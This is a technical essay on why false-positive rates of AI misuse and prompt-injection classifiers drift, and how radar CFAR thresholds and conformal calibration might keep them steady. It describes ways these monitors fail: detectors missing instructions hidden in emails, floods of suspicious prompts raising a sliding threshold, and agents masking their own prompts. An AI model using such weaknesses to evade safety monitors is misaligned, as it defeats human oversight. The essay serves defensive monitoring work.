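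For probes on Llama-3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in the shuffled test to 0.912 when each test dataset was new to the probe. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

A lower AUROC can come from attacks that score too low or benign prompts that score too high. Five of the datasets contain only benign text, so they show the false positives separately. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the Llama-3.1 probes flagged these shares when the dataset was new:

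| Benign dataset | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Dolly | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca (instructions) | 2.0% |
| SoftAge (prompts) | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts (varied prompts) | 7.6% |
| Enron (company emails) | 17.4% |

Fomin didn't choose 0.5 to meet a target false-positive rate, so these figures don't measure drift in the same way as the ToxicChat results. But a developer who checked the threshold on Dolly would see a false-positive rate more than 40 times lower than the rate on office emails. When the training data included other Enron emails, the classifier flagged only 0.8% of test emails, so training on examples from the new source removed most of the false positives.

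Fomin suspects that probes partly learn to recognise datasets. Eleven of the datasets contain only benign or only malicious text, so a probe can do well in the shuffled test by identifying a prompt's source. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time, using features that a second neural network extracts from Llama's activations. Of the 50 most influential features for detecting attacks, 28% on Llama and 44% on Gemma-3 27B lost at least half their weight when one particular dataset was left out of training.

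The evidence that these shortcuts cause the drop is weaker, and Fomin does not claim that they do. Removing the shortcut features hardly changed AUROC, perhaps because other features carry the same information. Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the datasets, which lowered accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The signals for a prompt's source and its harmfulness therefore seem to overlap, which may be why none of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried eliminated the drop.

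The same study shows how much a small change to the classifier can affect its false-positive rate. Fomin asked Llama-3.1 8B to judge prompts directly, using four versions of the instructions. The false-positive rate on a mixture of benign datasets ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%. The version that told the model to act as a security analyst had the highest rate and flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

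### Separating benign shift from attack shift

A frozen threshold can fail because benign text scores higher than before, or because new attacks score lower. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured both for detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email or other text that a model reads on a user's behalf. The study covers ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. For each detector, Biswas set the threshold to flag 1% of 399 benign prompts, then applied it unchanged to other benign text:

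| Benign text | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration prompts | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Benign prompts from a jailbreak dataset | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| Emails and tables | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Prompts with typical attack words | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

A threshold set on 399 prompts could easily have a true false-positive rate of 2% by chance, so chance may explain the two smallest increases, but it can't explain rates above 10%. No detector was the most stable on every source. ProtectAI v2's rate barely changed on the benign prompts from the jailbreak dataset, but it was by far the worst detector on the other two sources, so a test on one new source would not have predicted the results on the next.

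The prompts in the last row are a stress test, made up of harmless requests that deliberately include words common in attacks. If such prompts grew from 0% to 1% of a provider's benign traffic, and ProtectAI v2 flagged 1% of everything else, its overall false-positive rate would rise from 1% to about 1.45%.

The share of attacks missed changed differently from the false-positive rate. At the same frozen thresholds, the three detectors, in the order of the table, missed 55%, 53% and 84% of the attacks in the calibration dataset. They missed only 14%, 1% and 8% of the jailbreaks in the jailbreak dataset, where the two Prompt-Guard models wrongly flagged many benign prompts. They did worst on instructions hidden in emails and tables to do a different task from the one the user wanted, such as translating the answer or writing it in code, missing 69%, 69% and 97% of these.

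Biswas also found that missed attacks had average scores between 0.001 and 0.007, well below the thresholds, which ranged from 0.004 to 0.028. A provider therefore could not catch them by sending borderline cases to a human reviewer.

On emails and tables, ProtectAI v2 flagged 40% of the harmless documents and missed most of the hidden instructions, so moving the threshold in either direction would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. When Biswas raised the threshold until only 1% of the harmless documents were flagged, the detector missed 99.3% of the instructions that change the task. Harmless documents scored higher than attacked ones more than half the time, so no threshold could have made this detector useful on emails and tables.

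Biswas used a language model as a judge, with its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on the same calibration prompts. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents and missed 80.5% of the task-changing instructions. Its AUROC on these instructions was still 0.909, so lowering the threshold until it flagged 1% of harmless documents would probably have caught more attacks. A false-positive rate below the target therefore also deserves attention, because the provider is missing attacks it could catch without exceeding the target.

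The format of the text can affect the false-positive rate as much as its topic. The text-similarity filters in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* raised no alerts on the legitimate replies used to set their thresholds. With the same thresholds, they flagged 7.8% of one AI model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of another's when the requests were of new kinds and the sources were formatted differently. An earlier test with familiar request templates had produced no false alerts. Since the requests and the formats changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

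### From public datasets to a provider's traffic

All these experiments replace one population of prompts with another at once. This is a fair model of what happens when a company launches a product with a threshold set on curated data, or suddenly lets its chatbot read email. At an established service, usually only part of the traffic changes. If MTK's benign traffic on Llama-2 resembled Dolly and a tenth of it changed to resemble ToxicChat, the false-positive rate would rise from 5% to about 6.9%, compared with 23.6% if all of it changed.

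The targets in these studies are also much higher than the rates some companies operate at. Cunningham and colleagues report, for example, that Anthropic's system flagged about 0.05% of live queries. A test with 500 prompts can't measure drift at that level, because even a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag, on average, one prompt in every two such tests.

The relative drift may well be larger at low targets. As an illustration, if benign scores followed a bell curve and real users' prompts shifted the whole curve upward, a shift that raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 23.6% would raise a 1% rate to about 8% and a 0.1% rate to about 1.5%, or fifteen times the target. Real scores don't follow a bell curve so neatly, and the highest ones may come from a few unusual kinds of prompt, so the true rates could be much lower or higher.

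Public chat logs also leave out much of what a provider sees today. WildChat and ToxicChat record conversations with chatbots that are several generations old. They can't show how a threshold performs when an agent works through a company's private files for an hour, or how users reword their prompts after a false flag. A provider could compare languages, topics or conversation lengths within the logs, but the overall rates in these studies don't show those differences.

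None of the studies orders its benign prompts by date, so they can't show how quickly a fixed threshold's false-positive rate changes, which affects the choice of remedy. If the rate rises over months, a provider has time to label new prompts and recalibrate. But if it jumps within a day because a large customer has connected a new application, the provider needs a threshold that can adjust before new prompts are labeled.

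## How radar keeps its false-alarm rate constant

Radar engineers have worked since the 1960s on thresholds that adjust without labels. A radar sends out a pulse and measures the power of the echo from each small stretch of distance, called a cell. An aircraft shows up as a cell with unusually high power. But every cell also contains a background of receiver noise and clutter (unwanted echoes from rain, sea or ground), whose strength changes with place and weather. The radar reports a target when a cell's power is above a threshold, and its false-alarm rate is the share of target-free cells that exceed it.

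Constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detection computes a new threshold for every cell from the measurements around it.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

When the background is the sum of many small echoes, its power usually follows an exponential distribution. The probability that a cell with no target exceeds a threshold t is then e^(−t/μ), where μ is the mean power of the background. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold must be 6.91 times μ. If μ doubles and the threshold stays the same, the threshold is only 3.45 times the new mean, and the false-alarm rate rises to about 3.2%.

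Doubling the noise changes the false-alarm rate to its square root, so a lower target rate rises by a larger factor. A 0.1% rate rises 32-fold. In *Adaptive Detection Mode with Threshold Control* (1968), Finn and Johnson gave the example of a radar set for one false alarm per 100 million cells. Doubling the noise raises that rate 10,000-fold, typically producing more alarms than the radar's data processing can handle. Halving the noise squares the rate, so 0.1% becomes one in a million, and the radar misses weak targets that a lower threshold would catch.

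### Averaging the neighbouring cells

Finn and Johnson estimated the noise level from the cells around the one being tested. Their method, now called cell averaging, multiplies the mean power of these N reference cells by a fixed number a to get a threshold. The radar repeats this calculation for each cell and reports a target if the cell's power is above its threshold.

Suppose the tested cell contains only noise. Its power can be written as μE₀, and the powers of the reference cells as μE₁ to μE_N, where the E's are independent exponential variables with a mean of 1. A false alarm occurs when

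μE₀ > a × μ(E₁ + … + E_N) / N

The noise level μ appears on both sides and cancels, so the false-alarm rate depends only on a and N. μ also cancels with any other estimate that doubles when all the reference powers double. Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, lists sums, order statistics and geometric means as examples.

For a given set of reference cells, the probability of a false alarm is e^(−aE₁/N) × … × e^(−aE_N/N). Because the cells are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages, and each factor averages 1/(1 + a/N). The false-alarm rate P is therefore

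P = (1 + a/N)^(−N)

and the multiplier for a chosen rate is

a = N(P^(−1/N) − 1)

With 16 reference cells and a target of 0.1%, a is about 8.64.

### The cost of estimating the noise

If the engineers knew the noise level exactly, a multiplier of 6.91 would give a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If they estimated the noise as the mean of 16 cells, the same multiplier would give 0.32%, because low estimates add more false alarms than high estimates remove. An estimate 25% too low raises the rate from 0.1% to 0.56%, while one 25% too high lowers it to 0.02%. The larger multiplier compensates for this, but the rate is still 0.1% only on average over many windows, much as the conformal guarantee holds on average over many calibration samples.

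The higher threshold also makes the radar less sensitive. For example, a target's strength might fluctuate from pulse to pulse and average ten times the noise. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the radar would detect this target 53% of the time if the noise level were known, but it detects it 46% of the time with 16 reference cells. To be detected 50% of the time, a target must be about 25% stronger than if the noise level were known. Engineers call this extra strength the CFAR loss and usually state it in decibels, here about 1 decibel.

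More reference cells reduce the loss:

| Reference cells | Multiplier for a rate of 0.1% | Excess over known noise | Multiplier for one in a million | Excess over known noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.97 | 59% | 36.99 | 168% |
| 16 | 8.64 | 25% | 21.94 | 59% |
| 32 | 7.71 | 12% | 17.28 | 25% |
| 64 | 7.29 | 6% | 15.42 | 12% |

Finn and Johnson found that with 100 cells, detection was practically as good as with a known noise level.

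Lowering the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in a million requires only twice as many cells for the same loss. A threshold set at a sample quantile would need a thousand times as many measurements for the same relative precision. Cell averaging needs so few because it estimates only the mean from them. The exponential formula gives the rest of the distribution, including the rare high values that cause false alarms.

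### What the formula assumes

To use the formula, engineers must know which family of distributions the noise belongs to, but they don't need to know its level. Finn and Johnson calculated the effect of choosing the wrong family. They set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of one in 100 million, assuming that two thirds of the clutter's energy came from a steady echo. When the clutter was purely random, with no steady echo, the rate was 3,300 times the target, even though the threshold still followed the average power.

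Weinberg describes how this became a practical problem as radars began to resolve finer detail. Sea clutter no longer followed an exponential distribution and produced very strong echoes more often. He suggests the Pareto distribution as one model for it. For example, if clutter follows a Pareto distribution whose tail falls with the cube of the power, a threshold of 6.91 times the mean gives a false-alarm rate of 1.1% instead of 0.1%. If the threshold were set for a rate of one in a million by assuming an exponential distribution, the actual rate would be about 2,000 times too high.

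Engineers have since found rules that also adapt to the shape of the distribution, but only within certain families. According to Weinberg, such rules exist for three common models of clutter: the Weibull, the log-normal and one form of the Pareto distribution.

The cells must also be independent. If the 16 reference cells held only four independent measurements, each repeated four times, the multiplier of 8.64 would give a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, ten times the target. The mean of four independent measurements is much too low more often than the mean of 16, and the multiplier was calculated for 16.

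Finally, the tested cell must have the same noise as its neighbours. Finn and Johnson also discuss estimating the noise from repeated pulses in the tested cell itself. This avoids relying on neighbouring cells, but the noise must then stay the same from one pulse to the next.

### Edges, other targets and guard cells

Noise often differs between neighbouring cells, for example at the edge of a rain shower. Vrckovnik and Faubert (1990), in *An Investigation of CFAR Techniques for Airborne Radars*, describe two ways this can make the threshold wrong. If the tested cell is in clear air and some of its reference cells are in the rain, the threshold is too high and the radar can miss a target. The threshold is too low when the tested cell is in the rain and some reference cells are in clear air, which increases false alarms.

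Cell averaging still lets the false-alarm rate rise much less at an edge than a fixed threshold does. In Finn and Johnson's example, doubling the noise raised the rate 10,000-fold with a fixed threshold. With cell averaging, a doubling halfway through the reference window raised it less than 40-fold.

A second target among the reference cells also raises the threshold and can hide the target in the tested cell, which engineers call masking. A target can even mask itself, because its echo often spills into the adjacent cells. Radars therefore usually skip a few cells, called guard cells, on each side of the tested one. The reference cells are then further away, where the noise is more likely to differ from the noise in the tested cell.

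Greatest-of CFAR is designed for edges, such as the edge of a rain shower. It averages the reference cells on each side of the tested cell separately and uses the larger mean. Just inside a shower, the larger mean usually comes from the side that is in the rain. When the noise is uniform, this method reduces sensitivity only slightly. Rohling (1983), in *Radar CFAR Thresholding in Clutter and Multiple Target Situations*, calculated an additional loss of 0.24 decibels, or about 6%, for 16 reference cells and a target false-alarm rate of one in a million. Greatest-of CFAR doesn't help in the middle of a shower narrower than the window, because both sides then include clear air.

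Greatest-of CFAR makes masking worse. In Rohling's example with 16 reference cells, it multiplies the larger of two eight-cell means by 19.36. A second target adds an eighth of its power to one of these means, which raises the threshold by 2.4 times the target's full power. Two equally strong targets can therefore mask each other, however strong they are.

Smallest-of CFAR uses the smaller mean instead. It can find a target when the other targets are all on one side, but it produces many false alarms at edges. Vrckovnik and Faubert simulated an airborne radar that sorts echoes by distance and speed, with very strong ground echoes in 30 of its 128 speed channels. They raised each method's multiplier until the false-alarm rate over the whole map was about 0.1%. For one window size, greatest-of CFAR needed a multiplier of 14 and cell averaging needed 31. Smallest-of CFAR needed about 17,700,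 which would set the threshold so high that the radar would miss nearly every target.

All the false alarms in this simulation came from the channels with ground echoes, which made up 23% of the map. An overall rate of 0.1% therefore meant about 0.4% in those channels and zero elsewhere.

### Choosing one cell from a sorted list

Rohling proposed order-statistic CFAR, which is less sensitive to other targets. It sorts the N reference powers from lowest to highest and multiplies the k-th one by a number T. A few very strong echoes would be at the end of the list, so they have little effect on the k-th power.

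The false-alarm rate again has an exact formula. The k-th lowest of N exponential powers is the sum of k independent gaps, from zero to the lowest power, from the lowest to the second lowest, and so on. The gaps are themselves exponential, with means μ/N, μ/(N − 1) and so on. Averaging as before gives

P = N/(N + T) × (N − 1)/(N − 1 + T) × … × (N − k + 1)/(N − k + 1 + T)

which is equivalent to Rohling's formula. The noise level has cancelled here too. For 16 cells, k = 12 and a target of 0.1%, T is about 7.42. The threshold averages 9.63 times the noise, compared with 8.64 for cell averaging, so the method is less sensitive when the noise is uniform.

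With one very strong target among the reference cells, the average threshold rises by only 14%. With four, it rises to about 2.4 times its usual value, because the 12th-lowest power is then the highest of the 12 cells that contain only noise. With five, the 12th-lowest power comes from a target. The method can therefore tolerate up to N − k other targets, though it loses some sensitivity.

Rohling recommends setting k to about three quarters of N. He argues that order-statistic CFAR can be more sensitive than cell averaging even in uniform noise, but he compares order-statistic CFAR using 24 or 32 reference cells with cell averaging using only 16. The comparison is fair only if edges and other targets prevent cell averaging from using a larger window. With equal windows, cell averaging is more sensitive in uniform noise.

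Tonguz and Kassam (1990), in *The Variably Trimmed Mean CFAR Detector for Nonhomogeneous Background*, compared the methods in simulations with 24 reference cells and a target of 0.1%. For order-statistic CFAR, they used k = 21. At the edge, half the reference cells contained clutter ten times as strong as the receiver noise:

| Method | False-alarm rate at the edge | Detection with three other targets | Detection with four other targets |
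|---|---|---|---|
| Cell averaging | 2.1% | 34% | 26% |
| Greatest-of | 0.4% | 28% | 22% |
| Order-statistic | 1.3% | 64% | 41% |

With no other targets in the window, cell averaging would detect the target about 78% of the time. Order-statistic CFAR does much worse with four other targets than with three because k = 21 allows for only three.

Rohling reported an "almost ideal reaction" to areas of clutter, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.3% in the table. He based this on plots of a few simulated echoes, using 24 cells and k = 17. At the edge of a strong clutter area, 12 of the 24 reference cells may be clear, and these fill the bottom half of the sorted list. The 17th-lowest power is then only the fifth lowest among the 12 cells with clutter. For a target of 0.1%, the formula gives a false-alarm rate of about 6% here, compared with 3.2% for cell averaging. A survey of radar image analysis,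 *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018), also reports that order-statistic CFAR performs worse where the clutter changes.

Raising k reduces false alarms at edges but means the detector can tolerate fewer other targets nearby. Tonguz and Kassam tried to combine the advantages of sorting and averaging. Their method averages the k-th lowest power with any higher powers close to it and leaves out the rest, but they describe the improvement over order-statistic CFAR as minor. The older methods are still used as baselines. For example, *Lightweight Range-Angle Imaging Based Algorithm for Quasi-Static Human Detection* (2026) compares its method for finding people lying still indoors with cell-averaging and order-statistic CFAR.

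### Using only ranks

Order-statistic CFAR sorts the reference cells but still assumes exponentially distributed noise when setting its multiplier. Distribution-free rank detectors avoid this assumption by using only the tested cell's rank among the reference cells. As with conformal p-values, if the tested cell contains only noise and is exchangeable with its N reference cells, it has a 1/(N + 1) chance of ranking first, whatever the noise distribution.

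With 16 reference cells, the lowest possible false-alarm rate is therefore 1/17, or 5.9%. At that rate, ignoring the actual powers reduces detection only slightly if the noise is exponential. The rank detector detects 74% of fluctuating targets whose average power is ten times that of the noise, compared with 76% for cell averaging. But a rate of 0.1% would require 999 reference cells, and the noise is unlikely to be the same across so many.

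A radar can reach lower false-alarm rates with a small window by combining several pulses. If it requires the tested cell to rank first in three consecutive pulses, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.02%, provided the noise is independent from pulse to pulse. If the target's strength also varies independently, the detection rate is about 41%. Cell averaging reaches 37% at the same false-alarm rate with a single pulse, because it can act on one very strong echo. A rank detector treats an echo just above all its neighbours the same as one a thousand times stronger.

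Rank detectors still need the tested cell and its neighbours to have the same noise. If the tested cell is just inside an area of strong clutter and eight of its 16 reference cells are in clear air, it only has to exceed the other eight to rank first, so the false-alarm rate rises from 5.9% to about 11%. Masking also remains a problem, since a target can't rank first if a reference cell contains a stronger one.

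## Where radar's assumptions fail for prompts

To apply CFAR to prompts, a provider would treat each new prompt as the tested cell and the last N prompts as its reference cells. It could set the threshold at a fixed multiple of the reference prompts' mean score, or at a high quantile, such as the score that 0.1% of them exceed. It would update the threshold after every prompt and wouldn't need labeled prompts to do so.

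No published work appears to apply CFAR to text or to misuse classifiers. The closest adaptation is for sensors. *Restoring CFAR Validity for Single-Channel IoT Sensor Streams* (2026) uses the most recent frames of one sensor's signal as the reference cells. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, its order-statistic detector skips one frame as a guard and sets the threshold at 6.09 times the 24th-lowest value of 32 frames. The multiplier comes from Rohling's formula, which assumes exponential noise.

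*CFARnet* (2022) defines a CFAR detector as one whose false-positive rate is the same for every value of the unknown noise parameters. The simplest radar problem has one such parameter, the noise level. For prompts, the unknown is the mix of topics, languages and formats in benign traffic, which can't be reduced to a single number.

### Scores without a known shape

Misuse classifiers' scores usually lie between 0 and 1, with many near the ends of that range. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. On one set of test prompts, most predictions by Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard had a confidence of 90% to 100%, so the scores were close to 0 or 1. Newer guard models can have the same problem. *Safety Reconstructed*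 (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard ranks prompts well but makes confident mistakes much more often than the model the paper proposes.

The shape of the score distribution also differs between classifiers and between topics. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) scored 500 harmless prompts with each of four classifiers. Two gave scores tightly bunched near zero, while the other two gave wider distributions with heavier tails. But one of the first two scored 62% of a set of creative-writing prompts above 0.5, though some of those prompts may not have been harmless.

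When radar noise doubles, the ordinary echoes and the rare strong ones double together, so dividing by the mean removes the change. A change of topic can move the rare high scores without moving the ordinary ones, or the reverse. Suppose that 99.9% of benign prompts score 0.10, the rest score 0.90, and the provider sets the threshold at seven times the mean:

| Benign traffic | Mean score | Threshold | FPR |
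|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% score 0.10, 0.1% score 0.90 | 0.101 | 0.71 | 0.1% |
| 99% score 0.10, 1% score 0.90 | 0.108 | 0.76 | 1% |
| 99.9% score 0.15, 0.1% score 0.90 | 0.151 | 1.06 | 0% |

If a security course brings in more high-scoring prompts, the mean rises by only 7%, but the false-positive rate rises to ten times the target. If ordinary prompts score slightly higher, perhaps because users paste in longer documents, the threshold passes 1 and the system can't flag anything.

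Converting the scores to log-odds would remove their upper limit. The provider could then set the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the window's mean, but this keeps the false-positive rate stable only if the same share of benign prompts always scores above that threshold.

Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, examined a detector of unusual network traffic that fitted a multivariate bell curve to past measurements. At a threshold that should have flagged 2 of 200 time intervals, it flagged more than 60. Some alerts may have been justified, since the traffic included some file sharing and network scanning, but they concluded that the real distribution had much thicker tails than the curve.

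The provider can set the threshold at a quantile of the scores in the window without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. But it then can't use the formula that lets a radar work with 16 cells, so it needs thousands of prompts.

### Unrelated users and correlated bursts

Neighbouring radar cells are informative because rain that covers one cell usually covers the next, but neighbouring prompts often come from people with nothing in common. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests that 314,970 users sent to one hosting platform in a year, or about 190 per second. At that average rate, a window of 10,000 requests would cover less than a minute.

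Prompts from unrelated users are close to independent, so mixing them doesn't reduce the window's effective size for estimating the average false-positive rate. But few of those prompts are informative about any particular new one. If biology makes up 2% of benign traffic, only about 200 prompts in a window of 10,000 are about biology, so for a biology prompt the window is effectively 50 times smaller. A threshold that holds the average rate at 0.1% could still flag 5% of benign biology prompts, if all its false positives were about biology.

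Automated traffic reduces the effective size of the whole window, because a hundred near-identical calls from one program may add little more information than a single call, as with copied templates in a calibration sample. In Nixon and colleagues' data, about half of users' repeat requests to the same model came within 0.1 seconds of the previous one, and about 80% came within 10 seconds. In the two months with records of reused text, most requests shared either nearly all of their input with an earlier request or almost none.

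The problem differs between products. *ServeGen* (2025) found that requests to a general-purpose model came in bursts, probably in part because programs submit them in batches, while role-play traffic stayed steady throughout the day analysed. *FineServe* (2026) found that burstiness varies with the type and size of the model. A window long enough for a chat service may therefore be far too short for a model that customers mostly call from software.

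If prompts come in groups of m, the effective number of independent prompts is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two prompts in the same group exceeding the threshold. For 10,000 prompts in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 950. At a target rate of 0.1%, a sample of 950 independent benign prompts would have, on average, fewer than one above the threshold.

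An agent (a program in which a model works through a task in many steps) may also mask its own prompts, because a run of high-scoring ones raises the threshold for the next. Skipping a few guard cells wouldn't prevent this, because at 190 requests per second, ten seconds of traffic is 1,900 prompts. Leaving a user's own prompts out of the window when setting that user's threshold would make more sense, but this fails if one operator uses many accounts. Nixon and colleagues saw many users of one popular model become active at about the same time, and suggest that related accounts or coordinated applications could be the reason.

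Leong recommends sampling at the boundaries between sessions when traffic is highly correlated, but warns that this alone does not make prompts exchangeable.

### Why a sliding window fixes the flag rate

Like an unlabelled calibration sample, an unlabelled window fixes the flag rate instead of the false-positive rate. A single sample sets the threshold somewhat too high once, but a sliding window raises it further whenever high-scoring misuse becomes more common.

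If the system always flags 0.1% of traffic and misuse grows to 0.5%, it can catch at most a fifth of the misuse, however good the classifier is. The table compares this with a fixed threshold that flags 0.1% of benign prompts and 90% of misuse:

| Base rate of misuse | Flag rate, fixed threshold | Flag rate, sliding window | Highest possible detection rate, sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.1% | 100% |
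| 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.55% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 1% | 1.00% | 0.1% | 10% |

The sliding window also deprives the provider of a warning sign. When misuse rises from 0.01% to 0.5%, the number of flags increases fivefold with the fixed threshold but stays the same with the sliding window. The false-positive rate may even fall, because misuse displaces benign prompts among the highest-scoring prompts in the window.

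A fixed flag rate works reasonably well when misuse is much rarer than the target false-positive rate, even if benign topics change. But if that target is 0.01% and 0.01% of prompts are misuse, misuse could account for every flag.

Bridges and colleagues tested a related rule on simulated network traffic with about 2,500 detectors. Their rule fixes the number of alerts per minute instead of the share of traffic flagged, so the threshold becomes twice as strict when traffic doubles. They aimed for an average of at most one alert per minute and compared the rule with a fixed threshold set for the same limit:

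| Threshold | Detection rate | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.40% | 0.0035% | 86% |
| Adaptive | 0.21% | 0.0053% | 32% |

Both thresholds were so strict that they caught very little. But the adaptive threshold was strictest when there was most to catch, because traffic nearly doubled during the attack. Its false-positive rate was also higher, probably because it was more lenient in the quieter hours before the attack. Bridges and colleagues attribute the drop in precision to how they built the data, by adding attack traffic to ordinary traffic. But a real attack with many requests also adds to traffic, so the effect may not be limited to simulations.

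Someone could cause such a failure on purpose by sending a flood of suspicious prompts. This would raise the threshold for everyone, and other misuse could then pass below it. Bridges and colleagues describe a similar weakness in their rule and recommend a separate detector that monitors traffic volume. A provider could also count how many prompts exceed a second, fixed threshold. This count would also be useful for harmless floods, such as those caused by a security competition or a prompt that thousands of people copy.

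*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an open-source prompt-injection detector that adapts in the opposite direction. When a source repeatedly sends prompts that score just below the threshold, the detector lowers the threshold for that source. In one test with a normal threshold of 0.7, it blocked a prompt that scored 0.63 after ten that scored 0.65. Suspicious prompts from one source therefore don't make it easier for others to avoid detection. But honest users whose prompts often score just below the threshold, such as security researchers, would face more false positives.

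### Accuracy against speed

At a target rate of 0.1%, a window of 10,000 benign prompts contains about ten above the threshold, so sampling error alone is around ±60%. Reducing this to ±25% takes 64,000 independent prompts. The platform that Nixon and colleagues studied receives that many requests in under six minutes. A product with 10,000 prompts a day needs more than six days to collect them, so its window would mix weekdays with weekends and could include several changes of topic.

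Usage also changes over longer periods. In Nixon and colleagues' data, the most popular models changed during the year, and the median answer length fell from a few hundred tokens to below one hundred. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) lists adapting to changes in both benign and malicious behaviour as one requirement for a jailbreak detector.

A long window reacts slowly. If benign prompts suddenly become ten times as likely to exceed any high threshold, the false-positive rate jumps from 0.1% to 1%, then falls as new prompts replace old ones in the window. It is still 0.53% when new prompts fill a tenth of the window and 0.18% when they fill half.

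By the time 64,000 new prompts have filled the window, the system has wrongly flagged about 164 of them. It would have flagged 64 at the target rate and 640 with a fixed threshold. The sliding window prevents most of the extra false positives, but a product that receives 10,000 prompts a day takes over three days to replace half the window. A window of 10,000 prompts would recover more than six times as fast, but its threshold would move noticeably at random even when traffic is steady.

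A provider can detect a change in its prompts much sooner than it can measure the new threshold. Leong's monitor compares the distribution of the last 100 scores with that of an earlier sample, and it detected abrupt changes after about 40 prompts on average. Those changes were extreme, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. A different monitor, which adds up small deviations over time, needed about 930 prompts to detect a change in a simulation where only 4% of the prompts changed.

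Such monitors can mistake ordinary variety for a shift. When Leong tested the first monitor on a mixture of benign sources, including code, fiction and longer conversations, its rate of falsely reporting a shift rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. This rate is separate from the share of benign prompts that a classifier flags. Recalibrating the monitor on a representative sample of the mixture reduced its false-alarm rate to 2.6%.

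### What providers can still borrow from radar

Local normalisation can still work if "local" means similar prompts instead of recent ones. A provider could compare biology prompts with other biology prompts, and coding agents' requests with those of other coding agents, and give each group its own threshold. Small groups worsen the conflict between accuracy and speed. If a product receives 200 biology prompts a day, collecting 64,000 takes 320 days.

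Trimming the highest values from the window also has to work differently for prompts. Radar engineers are still developing ways to keep strong echoes out of the noise estimate. *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025) describes a detector for windows that contain spillover from strong targets. In radar, engineers can correct for the values they leave out because they know the noise distribution. With prompts, removing the highest scores would make the threshold too low, as it does in a calibration sample. The network detector that flagged more than 60 intervals instead of two had discarded the most unusual 15% of the data before fitting its curve, and Bridges and colleagues mention this as a likely reason for the error.

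Trimming by source is safer, for example by limiting how many prompts any one account or template can contribute to the window. An agent loop, or a flood from a few accounts, then has little influence on the threshold. But the window no longer matches the traffic, so if the accounts that reach the limit send many harmless prompts with high scores, the realised false-positive rate will be above the target.

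A provider can also limit how far the threshold may move, for example by allowing only thresholds that flagged between 0.05% and 0.2% of the last clean calibration sample. A flood could then raise the threshold no higher than the one that flagged 0.05%. The same limit would prevent a full correction after a real change in benign prompts. In the example of the tenfold shift, the false-positive rate would remain at 0.5% or above.

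The limits on the threshold should also account for detection, because Tehabsim and colleagues found that a threshold can meet its false-positive target and still miss most attacks of a particular kind. When the threshold reaches a limit, the provider has to look at the prompts themselves, because it can't tell from the scores alone whether misuse or benign traffic has changed.

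## Adapting to a changed mix of prompts without new labels

A provider can often keep its old calibration sample after the mix of prompts changes. If biology prompts have become five times as common, the provider can give biology its own threshold, or count the old biology scores five times as heavily when it sets a shared threshold for all prompts. Neither correction needs new labels, because both use the benign scores from old prompts and use the new traffic only to measure how the mix has changed.

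### A threshold for each group

Suppose a provider sorts prompts into K groups, such as languages, topics, products or session types, and sets each group's threshold from that group's own benign prompts. If group g makes up a share π_g of benign traffic and has a false-positive rate F_g, the overall rate is

FPR = π₁F₁ + π₂F₂ + … + π_K F_K

When every group's false-positive rate is at the target α, this equals α(π₁ + π₂ + … + π_K), which is α whatever the mix because the shares add up to 1. In the earlier example, the overall false-positive rate tripled under a single threshold when biology grew from 2% to 10% of benign traffic. If both groups had been at 0.1%, the overall rate would have stayed at 0.1%.

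Keeping each group's false-positive rate within 25% of a 0.1% target takes 64,000 benign calibration prompts per group, so 20 groups need 1.28 million. A provider that cares only about the overall rate needs fewer, because errors in different groups partly cancel. With 16 equally large groups and 4,000 prompts from each, every group's rate is uncertain by about ±100%, but the overall rate by only ±25%. If one group then grows to half of all traffic, the overall uncertainty doubles to about ±50%.

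*Mondrian* conformal prediction, which *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) credits to Vovk and colleagues, applies the conformal rule separately in each group. Its guarantee is exact, but only if no prompt belongs to two groups. A provider with 10 languages, 8 topics and 3 products would therefore need a group for each of the 240 combinations, and over 15 million benign prompts in total. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) allows groups to overlap. In this example, the threshold could be the sum of one adjustment for the language, one for the topic and one for the product, which takes 21 adjustments instead of 240 thresholds. The false-positive rate is then right for Spanish prompts and for biology prompts, but not necessarily for Spanish biology prompts.

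That method solves a new regression for every prompt it evaluates, which is a drawback for a filter that has to respond immediately. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) needs only one regression for all prompts. It also allows a prompt to belong partly to more than one group, so a prompt that is half English and half Korean can count towards both languages.

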